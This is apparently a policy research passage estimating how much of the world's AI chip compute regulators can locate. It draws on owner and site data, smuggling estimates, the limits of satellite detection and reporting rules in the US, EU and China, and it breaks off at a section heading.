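All of this treats a data center as a single cluster, but it may not be one. Epoch AI defines a data center as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that share a hardware owner or operator. The buildings need not be connected by a fast network. Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster required fast connections, and satellite images can't show the cables inside a building.

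Pilz and colleagues considered four ways to draw the boundary:

- chips in one building
- chips on one campus
- chips within a fixed distance, such as two or five miles
- any set of chips that can train a large model together, however far apart

They chose the campus. A single-building rule would have split up machines that work together, and they seldom knew the exact locations that a distance rule needs. The last option is closest to what regulators care about, but it depends on network designs that owners almost never publish. Even with the campus rule, they marked 20 entries as unclear and concluded that eight were probably spread over several sites. They also included clusters with poor networks, because upgrading the network costs only about 10–20% as much as the whole cluster. If a rule exempted slow networks, owners could therefore avoid it fairly cheaply and upgrade just as cheaply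 later.

Even deciding where a campus ends takes some judgment. Epoch AI traces the boundary from the land that builders have cleared. At Abilene, the eight main buildings cover about a tenth of the site, which leaves plenty of room for more chips inside the same boundary.

Whether buildings count separately makes little difference at Abilene, where each one has about 127,000 H100e, enough to require its own report. At Zhangbei it matters for the lower threshold of 10^19, because the six buildings have about 5,300 H100e each. That is just over the threshold, and the error in the estimate could put them on either side.

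Large sites may also hold the machines of several customers. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. In June it listed no chip owner or user for DayOne's campus in Johor, Malaysia, which had about 280,000 H100e. If ten customers each had a tenth of it on separate networks, none of them would have a cluster above the threshold, although the campus has more than five times as much compute as the threshold requires. The June list gives a sense of how much this could matter:

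| If every site were really | Minimum size of site to pass | Share of the known compute in clusters above 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 50,500 H100e | 97% |
| Two equal clusters | 101,000 | 89% |
| Four equal clusters | 202,000 | 66% |
| Ten equal clusters | 505,000 | 33% |

Splitting every site into ten clusters is far-fetched, since owners build the biggest sites so that the chips can work together. Splitting into two or four is quite plausible for campuses that an operator rents to several companies, and outsiders could not tell whether a campus was split.

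Linking distant campuses has the opposite effect. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at more than one campus. Epoch AI considers clusters that span several campuses uncommon and says developers haven't yet built one at the scale of the largest sites. Counting linked campuses as one cluster would add almost nothing to the known total, because the known sites below the threshold hold so little compute. It could add much more among the unlisted sites, where an owner might have several linked sites that are each too small to report.

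Some owners would exceed the threshold only if all their chips were counted together. Tesla, for example, would pass with its 120,000 H100e, wherever the chips are. If a rule counted each company's total, all the compute of the five hyperscalers would be reportable, which was 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. CoreWeave and xAI would bring the share to 78%, before counting any smaller or Chinese companies. That figure is firmer than the two-thirds estimate for sites because it is based on sales and company accounts, not guesses about unlisted buildings. But a regulator couldn't tell from a company's total where its chips are.

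## How much is unaccounted for, and could it be found?

Without a register or a complete map, a regulator can still estimate by subtraction how much compute it is missing:

unaccounted compute = chips made − chips retired − chips traced

Nobody knows any of these three terms exactly. Researchers use the number of chips sold in place of the number made. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts sales or shipments, which leaves out chips still in the designers' warehouses. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Those chips have a known owner, so leaving them out does not change the amount unaccounted for.

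Epoch AI effectively assumes that no chips have been retired, which is close enough while so few chips are old. The exception is CoreWeave, where it assumed that about half of the 17,000 older GPUs from 2022 went out of service during 2023. The amount unaccounted for therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as traced.

| Traced to | Date | Total (H100e) | Traced | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
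| A named company | End of 2025 | 20.2 million sold | 15.7 million | 4.5 million |
| A named company, or Chinese buyers as a group | End of 2025 | 20.2 million sold | 16.8 million | 3.4 million |
| A known site | December 2026 | About 36 million running | 16.5 million | About 19 million |

Most of the compute missing from the map belongs to well-known companies, such as Google, and a regulator could ask them where their chips are. The 3.36 million H100e whose owners Epoch AI doesn't name would be harder to locate.

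### What is left after tracing

The unnamed category is what remains after the other estimates are subtracted, so any errors in those estimates carry over to it. If the estimates for the seven named American companies were 5% too high, about 0.8 million H100e would move into the unnamed category, increasing it by almost a quarter. The Oracle mistake that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 had inflated the world total by only 5% but the unnamed category by about 30%.

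Koopmanschap and Barten start from the same ownership data. They judge that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million to its owners, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They don't show a calculation, but what is known about the unnamed owners allows a rough one. Tesla has 0.12 million H100e, and government-backed "sovereign AI" projects bought about 1.3 million in 2025. The 15 neoclouds that rank below CoreWeave own at most 0.85 million, and some of that may already be in the sovereign projects:

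3.36 million − 0.12 million − 1.3 million ≈ 1.9 million

1.9 million − 0.85 million ≈ 1.1 million

The public does not even know what kind of organization owns between 1.1 and 1.9 million H100e. This range is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, though a little higher. It also understates how much compute is untraced, because it leaves out chips known to belong to some sovereign project even when nobody knows which one.

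Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but Epoch AI's figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e), so the number of physical chips to search for depends on the model. A million H100e could be about 395,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 6.7 million of the slower H20s it made for China.

The million missing H100e is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since nobody can hide more chips than are missing. The bound is very loose, because a single site with a million H100e would need more than a gigawatt and would rank among the five largest in the world. It also applies only to owners whom nobody has traced. A company with a known total could have a large site that isn't on any public map, as Google probably does. The bound also grows with the world's total compute. If the same 5% were missing at the end of 2026, it would be about 2.6 million H100e.

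### Chips smuggled into China

Some of the unnamed owners are in China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The sales total already includes smuggled chips, so smuggling affects who holds the stock but not its size.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the scale of AI chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report draws on coverage by six news outlets, one of which described a single order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, compared with roughly $31,000 on the open market. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for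 listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS describes the data as patchy and likely unreliable.

Their model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one moves in a year. Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, gives the ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips. Taking the middle of each range on a multiplicative scale gives:

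√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 sellers

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips each

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips in 2024

The published median is about 140,000 smuggled chips. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, which is why CNAS said only that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same flow of chips from both ends, diversion and resale. Its diversion estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels. These allegations total about 282,000 H100e, and 89% of that comes from two alleged cases, involving servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e).

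Epoch AI then makes two kinds of correction. Some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, which lowers the figure. Nobody has caught most of the smuggling, which raises it. A simplified version of the calculation uses three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the roughly 30,000 H100e in the smaller cases. It then applies Epoch AI's median assumptions that 80% of the reporting is accurate and that 25% of smuggling comes to light:

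(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. In the simplified version, a rate of 80% gives about 190,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. The evidence for the rate is thin, and Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion, about 25% of which is detected, and corporate fraud, 33% of which is detected. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

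The resale estimate follows the CNAS method but raises the maximum sales per seller for the months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. It comes to 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI's headline figure, the average of the two simulations, is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

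The low end of the combined interval is higher than the low end of either estimate because the combination averages two sets of random draws, and a very low draw in one set is rarely paired with a very low draw in the other. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two methods make independent errors. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so a regulator should treat 200,000 as possible.

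| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's H100e figures are higher than the others mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS model for its resale estimate.

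Customs data provide a more independent check on the median estimate. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case corresponds to about 141,000 H100e, or $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e on this one route. Some of those servers may have held no AI chips, and the two countries may classify goods differently, but the gap is about the size one would expect if the median estimate were right.

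### Court cases and trade records

Since Epoch AI published its estimate in April, a contractor linked to Super Micro has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The plea came in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). In March, prosecutors had charged the contractor and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology. One of the other two, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

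The plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but the number of chips that reached China is still uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion in servers did. Counting the full $2.5 billion would add about 110,000 H100e to the simplified estimate above.

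The Megaspeed figure comes from subtracting the chips found from the chips imported, as a regulator would do with a chip register. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China or in storage, or the two counts may cover different things, so Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

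C4ADS also searched trade and procurement records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. The shipments are worth about half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro indictment, which suggests that public records can prove a route exists but capture almost none of the volume.

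If Epoch AI's estimates are right, smuggled chips move from the unnamed owners to China in the ownership table:

| | Official purchases only | Plus median smuggling estimate | Plus upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million H100e | 1.78 million | 2.72 million |
| Unnamed owners | 3.36 million | 2.70 million | 1.76 million |
| China's share of the world total | 5.5% | 9% | 13.5% |

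At the upper end, nearly half of the compute with unnamed owners would be in China, and Chinese companies would have smuggled more compute than they bought or made legally. Epoch AI assumes that none of the diverted chips came from sales it had credited to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. That seems reasonable, because the known cases went through server makers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. If the assumption is wrong, the named owners have fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

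A regulator learns only a little from moving chips between rows. It learns that perhaps 660,000 H100e are probably in China, but not which companies have them or which buildings they are in.

### How small a site can satellites find?

If sales records don't lead to a chip, someone could look for the building that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. This limit depends on cooling, which researchers also measure at known sites. The table gives their reasoning and a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of the number of data centers of all kinds at each size.

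| Size | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units, also common on ordinary commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

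A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so towers beside a building that small stand out.

The only direct test behind the 10-megawatt figure used a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to estimate well how often the method misses small data centers. A classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

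Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the classifier found, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. False alarms could matter more than misses. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of a million industrial buildings would give analysts 10,000 false alarms to check, while Pilz and Heim estimate that there are at most 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Most of those would hold ordinary servers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's resources might find smaller sites.

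Knowing where to look is also harder than recognizing a data center in a picture. Epoch AI generally looks for sites of 100 megawatts or more, ten times the classifier's limit. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group says some data centers do not appear in any news story, rumor or database. xAI's Atlanta cluster, at about 17 megawatts, is above the classifier's limit, but Epoch AI knows its chip count from a county filing.

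How much of the missing compute lies between those two limits? Under the earlier assumption that the sites Epoch AI hasn't listed are all below 100 megawatts and spread evenly across sizes, the 19 million H100e at those sites would divide as follows:

10 to 100 megawatts: 0.9 × 19 million ≈ 17 million H100e

below 10 megawatts: 0.1 × 19 million ≈ 2 million H100e

If that guess is right, a more thorough search could find about nine-tenths of the compute missing from the map. Satellites would be little help in finding the rest, which is about 5% of the compute running worldwide. The old American reporting threshold, at roughly 58 megawatts, is well within the findable range. A threshold of 10^19 operations per second, at about 6 megawatts, falls in the gap the classifier test didn't cover.

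The amount of compute a site can hold without being recognized will probably grow every year. Cooling equipment shows how much power a site uses, but the rules are based on computing speed, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Ten megawatts of computing equipment provides about 6,600 H100e at the Atlanta cluster's efficiency and about 14,000 H100e at the efficiency of Google's TPUv7s.

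Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites but need access to the airspace. Electricity records could reveal a steady 10-megawatt load, but only if the utility cooperates, and factories, bitcoin mines and hospitals can have steady loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that building permits, informants and whistleblowers might fill some of the gap, but smaller sites have fewer employees and leave fewer traces.

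### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, ensuring new chips go only to those facilities, and finding computing capacity that is already outside them. They expect the search for outside capacity to fail first as thresholds fall. It is also the task that treaty proposals cover least. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include satellite surveillance, but two have no measure for finding hidden facilities.

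The other tasks depend much less on the size of a site. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its first building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers will increasingly be able to train one model across many sites, so a search for large buildings could miss relevant activity. Chips are also closer to what the rules are meant to control, and their supply chain is narrow. They would still monitor both chips and data centers.

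Scher and Thiergart's simplest method needs no new technology. Owners declare their chips, inspectors visit to count them, and cameras then monitor whether the chips stay in place. A more advanced version would verify each chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. That would spare owners the visits, but they think chips need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on it.

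Regulators would need to track chips beyond the first buyer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A record of the original sale would show a US-based buyer and would be out of date after the first resale. A register would need an entry for every transfer and disposal, along with occasional physical counts like the one at Megaspeed.

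Because the stock is growing, a late start would leave more chips with unnamed owners, but the chips missed before a register began would become a smaller share of the total. Suppose a perfect register of new chips had begun in January 2026. The 3.36 million H100e with unnamed owners would have stayed unnamed, but their share of the stock would have fallen from 17% to about 6% by the end of the year, if the total reached 52 million. Without a register, about 8.7 million H100e would have unnamed owners by then if the unnamed share stayed the same. The older chips would remain a problem for the three to six years they are likely to last, since together they have more than twice the compute of the largest data center now known.

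## What share can a regulator see today?

No government or research group appears to have published an estimate of the share a regulator can see. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest. They report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to a company and have located sites holding 15% of the total. But they don't combine the two figures, and the 15% comes from an early edition of Epoch AI's map, which now covers 46%. The nearest official measure, in the OECD's *AI Compute*, counts the cloud regions of major providers, so it doesn't show how many chips anyone can see. The combined figures below are this report's own calculations from published data, and several depend on assumptions that could be off by a few points.

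### What anyone can learn from public sources

A regulator with no legal powers could still read everything that Epoch AI and others publish.

| What outsiders know | Share | Of which compute | Range | Largest source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip exists | More than 90% | All chips, end of 2025 | 90–100% | Chipmakers missing from the sales data |
| Its owner's name | 78% | Chips sold by the end of 2025 | 75–81% | How Nvidia's sales divide between customers |
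| Its site | 46% | Chips running in December 2026 | 30–79% | How many chips are running worldwide |
| Its main user's name | 38% | Chips running at the end of 2025 | 27–55% | How Google and Meta divide their chips |

The range for owners is based on the assumption that the five hyperscalers hold between 55% and 65% of Nvidia's compute, five points either side of Epoch AI's estimate. The range for users runs from the sum of the low ends of Epoch AI's intervals for five developers to the sum of the high ends, so all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either extreme.

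A mistake in Nvidia's prices would hardly change the owner share, because it would inflate or shrink the named owners' chips and the world total together. But it would change the site share, because the world total would shift much more than the estimates for known sites.

The dates and the denominators differ too. The owner share covers every chip sold by the end of 2025, including some that were still with the companies that assemble servers. The site share covers only chips running a year later. To compare them, both have to refer to all chips sold by the end of 2026, which was about 52 million H100e by extrapolation. If the hyperscalers bought 60–65% of the year's new compute, they own 33.5 to 35.1 million. xAI's Colossus sites hold about 1.8 million. CoreWeave told investors to expect about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI, which would be roughly 1.8 million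 H100e if the new half is as efficient as the Abilene campus. Anthropic's order of TPUs adds 1.4 million:

named owners: 38.5 to 40.1 million ÷ 52 million ≈ 74–77%

known sites: 16.5 million ÷ 52 million ≈ 32%

The owner share has therefore probably changed little in a year. The site share is much lower on this basis because so many chips have not yet been installed.

Some running chips are missing from the map because Epoch AI mostly limits it to data centers that opened in 2024 or later. An older building that a cloud company has refitted with new chips may not appear, however large it is.

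Outsiders know less about who uses the compute than the 38% figure suggests. The firmest estimate is for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Epoch AI says together used 20–30% of the compute running at the end of 2025. This estimate covers whole companies, and the contracts for individual buildings are often secret. Outsiders know both the location and the main users of Colossus 1 and 2, Abilene and New Carlisle, which together hold about 3.6 million H100e, or 10% of the world's running compute. Even there, they can't tell which chips are training models and which are serving customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving its products, but that split is for the whole company, not individual sites.

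### Why the shares can't be multiplied

It is tempting to multiply 78% by 46% and conclude that outsiders know both the owner and the site of 36% of the world's compute. That would be right only if a chip with a named owner were no more likely than any other to be on the map. Without that assumption, the two shares only set limits on the overlap:

at least: 78% + 46% − 100% = 24%

at most: 46%

The overlap could be as low as 24% only if every chip without a named owner sat at a site that Epoch AI has found. Those chips include the hardest ones to find, which were smuggled into China or are spread among small rental companies. The five largest known sites, which belong to SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, hold 30% of the mapped compute.

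The true figure must be close to the top of the range. The known exceptions are DayOne's campus in Malaysia, for which Epoch AI listed no chip owner in June, and Chinese sites, whose owners appear in the sales data only as "China". DayOne's campus and the four Chinese sites with published estimates hold about 0.6 million H100e, or 4% of the mapped compute, which leaves an overlap of about 44%. Mapped sites owned by smaller cloud companies could lower this by another few points.

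| | Site known | Site unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner named | 44% | 34% | 78% |
| Owner not named | 2% | 20% | 22% |
| Total | 46% | 54% | 100% |

The cells treat the owner share as if it applied to the chips running in December 2026, so they could be off by a few points. Uncertainty about sites matters more, because if the map covers only 30% of running compute, the share with a named owner but no known site rises from 34% to about 49%.

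Multiplying the shares also gives the wrong answer for reporting thresholds. Sites above the old American threshold of 10^20 operations per second probably hold 68% of running compute (58–86%, depending on the map's coverage). Multiplying 46% by 68% gives 31%, but known sites above the threshold hold about 45%, because nearly every site on the map is above it.

### Unreported or unfindable?

Most of the 54% of running compute that is unmapped, including the 34% with a named owner, is missing because no law requires anyone to report it. A government with authority over the owners could ask them for this information.

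A good part of the compute without a named owner is within somebody's reach too. At the end of 2025 it broke down roughly as follows:

| Holder | Share of world compute | Who could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects | 6% | The government behind each project |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 5.5% | China |
| The 15 neoclouds below CoreWeave | Up to 4% | Their home governments |
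| Tesla | Less than 1% | The United States |
| Holders nobody has described | 5–9% | Nobody, until someone finds them |

Regulators can still find some of the undescribed holders. Satellites can recognize a data center above about 10 megawatts, and smaller sites probably hold about 5% of the world's running compute. Regulators would miss a chip only if its holder is unknown and its site is too small for satellites to recognize, so they would miss at most about 5% of running compute. The share is probably lower, since some small sites belong to universities and ordinary businesses that would answer a letter.

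The 5% assumes that owners answer truthfully and that nobody is hiding a large site, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a hidden site. Still, as a rough estimate, a law could reveal at least nine-tenths of the compute that is now unmapped, and finding the rest would require better detection. This estimate doesn't address which government could pass such a law.

### Four observers

All governments can read the same public sources, so they differ mainly in whom they can order to report and what their current rules require. A useful fourth case is a hypothetical international body to which every member state forwards its reports.

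| Observer | Could demand a report on | Receives a report on today | Why the range is wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82% (78–87%) | Probably a few percent | Nobody has identified the operators of many foreign data centers |
| European Union | 5% (4–9%) | 2–3%, without knowing which sites hold AI chips | Few estimates of Europe's share exist, and many sites don't respond |
| China | 10% (5.5–14%) | Perhaps 5% | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
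| International body | Nearly everything, if every state joins | Perhaps a tenth | It depends on its members' laws |

**United States.** The 82% consists of the 72% of compute that is on American soil and another 10% that American companies operate elsewhere. The low end of the range is the 78% that named American companies own. The high end comes from a gap in the survey of foreign data centers by Richardson and colleagues, who couldn't identify an operator for 25% of the value of AI projects. If American companies ran all of those, the reach would be:

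0.72 + 0.18 × (0.56 + 0.25) ≈ 87%

Regulators receive reports on very little of this compute. No federal rule requires the owner of a cluster in the United States to declare it, so the US government has the least right to information about the chips it could most easily inspect. Export licenses produce records on some of the 18% of compute outside the United States and China, but many buyers there never needed one. DayOne's campus in Malaysia, for example, was running long before Malaysia came under the license requirement in November 2026. The new rule has had little time to produce records. At current growth rates, about 4% of the world's AI compute left the factories in the rule's first two weeks. Even if every one of those chips sold outside the United States and China had gone to the five newly listed countries, the licenses would cover less than 1% of the world's compute.

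The cluster rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 would have made a large difference. It would have covered clusters that were both within American reach (82%) and above the threshold (68%), and the same limits apply as before:

at least: 82% + 68% − 100% = 50%

at most: 68%

The main uncertainty for the US government is legal. A single rule could raise the share of AI compute it receives reports on from a few percent to more than half, while no plausible improvement in satellite analysis would change those reports.

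The gap is just as wide for users, since OpenAI and Anthropic rented their 18% of the world's running compute almost entirely from American companies. ChinaTalk argues that the American government can't know how Chinese customers use compute without a know-your-customer scheme, and hopes that officials secretly keep a credible estimate. If they do, regulators can see a larger share than anyone can calculate from public data.

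**European Union.** Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (unrelated to Dean's forecast of the same title) puts Europe's share of AI compute at 5%. If Europe had a quarter to a half of the compute outside the United States and China, its share would be between 4% and 9%. European companies add little through their operations abroad. In the survey of foreign data centers, operators from outside the host country, the United States and China ran 12% of projects but accounted for a negligible part of the value.

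The European duty to report, on the other hand, is broad. It starts at 500 kilowatts, a size that almost any AI cluster of consequence exceeds. The trouble is that many operators don't comply. About 770 facilities reported in the first round, or 36% of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Germany did better, with 335 of 529 sites in a sample table in the *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a study that the consultancy EY and the Borderstep Institute carried out for the European Commission. Applying those two rates to Europe's 5% gives:

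5% × 36% ≈ 1.8%

5% × 63% ≈ 3.2%

This assumes that sites with AI chips report as often as other sites do, which nobody has checked. Large operators may well be more diligent than small ones. The German table is also incomplete, because its counts of reporting sites by type add up to only 230, leaving 105 reporting sites without a category.

Later rounds don't seem to have solved these problems. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round. The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed how poor some of it was. The European Commission publishes a dashboard of aggregated figures.

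Many operators couldn't answer a question about AI chips if one were added to the form. In a colocation data center, customers install their own machines in rented space. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data center industry's association, points out that the operator neither owns that equipment nor has access to it, yet has to report on its capacity. The rules make allowances for this, for example by accepting estimates in the first two rounds of reporting. A useful question about chips would have to go to the customer as well.

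Five developers use about 38% of the world's running compute. All five presumably have to notify the European Commission of their large training runs under the AI Act, but those notices don't add to the count of chips regulators can see.

**China.** The range in the table runs from official purchases alone to ChinaTalk's broader count. Chinese officials publish national totals, so some agency must be collecting the parts. The forecast total for the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.05 million H100e. If that total leaves out smuggled chips entirely, it covers this much of the compute inside China:

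1.05 million ÷ (1.12 million + 0.66 million) ≈ 59%

The result is 74% with the low estimate of smuggling and 39% with the high one. Nobody outside China knows whether the official count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so owners have less reason to hide them from Beijing than from Washington. But Beijing has told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware out of the country, which gives them a reason to hide any they have.

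Beijing can see little compute abroad through Chinese data center operators, who had 5% of the value in the foreign survey and a share of the value of AI projects that rounds to 0%. Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries are a better source, because Beijing can ask these tenants directly. The chips they rent make up about 2% of the world's stock.

An international body that only forwarded its members' existing reports would have the same gaps as those reports. The second-to-last column adds up to perhaps a tenth of the world's compute, and the European part of that wouldn't identify AI chips. If every member adopted the old American cluster threshold, the body would receive reports on about 68%. If members instead required each company to declare its total compute, the figure would be 91–95%, with only the undescribed holders missing.

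If the United States and China both join, it matters less which other states do. The United States could require reports on 82% of compute and China on 10%, so those two alone would cover about 92%. Without China, the body could never get much above 90%, and it would not cover the compute that the other members most want to know about.

More members would also mean more duplicate reports, because a host country and the United States could both report the same American-operated site. The body would need a site identifier on every form to avoid counting those chips twice.

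In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose building controls into future AI chips, and consider a census of this kind for existing chips, which lack those controls. They think chipmakers' records and government registries would make very high coverage fairly easy, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centers. The 91–95% estimate fits that view. They are more doubtful that a census could be complete, since a government could press its own companies to falsify records, and nobody could prove that it had no secret data center. They would settle for a gap no worse than other marginal sources of compute, such as consumer graphics cards.

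Existing records would also need a lot of cleaning. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* found that only 482 of the 786 entries in Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters had both a confirmed location and a performance figure. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check suspected sites in person and that the international body have access to purchase records, so that it could compare owners' declarations with chipmakers' sales.

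Even a small unreported share can be a lot of hardware. One percent of the stock at the end of 2026 is about 520,000 H100e, enough for ten clusters at the old American threshold or a hundred of 5,000 H100e each. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. An international body that received reports on 95% of the world's compute would still have about 2.6 million H100e to account for.

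## Can the share serve as a standing signpost?

The visible share is measured at one moment, but a reporting rule has to work for years, and the main buyers of chips can change within months. A government that relies on such a rule needs an early sign that chips are going to owners or places the rule doesn't cover. Military planners have a method for choosing such signs.

### Assumptions, signposts and triggers

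*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research organization, developed for the US Army. Military planners usually prepared for one most likely future, extrapolated from current trends, and the end of the Cold War made that look unwise. With RAND's method, planners start from an existing plan and ask what has to stay true for it to work.

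In this method, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's plans. It is important if the organization would have to change its plans significantly if the assumption proved false, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the planning period. A signpost is an event, or the crossing of a set value, that clearly shows planners that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. Planners also devise shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it does.

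The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, for example, was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet suppliers to 35% of their markets, but a thaw in relations could have ended that agreement. Shell's planners therefore watched for the rise of Soviet reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As a hedge, Shell worked harder to cut the platform's cost.

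Know-your-customer and cluster-reporting rules depend on the assumption that a few large operators, whom the government can identify, hold most of the compute that matters. That assumption could fail if smaller cloud companies or government-backed projects outbuy the hyperscalers, or if Google sells more TPUs to others. Dewar and colleagues recommend several signposts for an assumption that can fail in several ways, and they warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and hard to fake. In one of their Army examples, the United Nations might replace the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would have proved little, and so would three in the next four conflicts, so planners have to judge how many interventions amount to a signal.

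The RAND definition makes the threshold part of the signpost. Later work on adaptive policy separates them, treating the signpost as the indicator and the trigger as the value at which a government must reconsider its policy. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, ask planners to commit to some actions now and set up a framework to guide later ones. Researchers have applied such methods to flood protection, where a dike that is adequate today may not be in fifty years. A good trigger is reached early enough to build the next dike in time, but not decades before it is needed.

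### How fast the share can move

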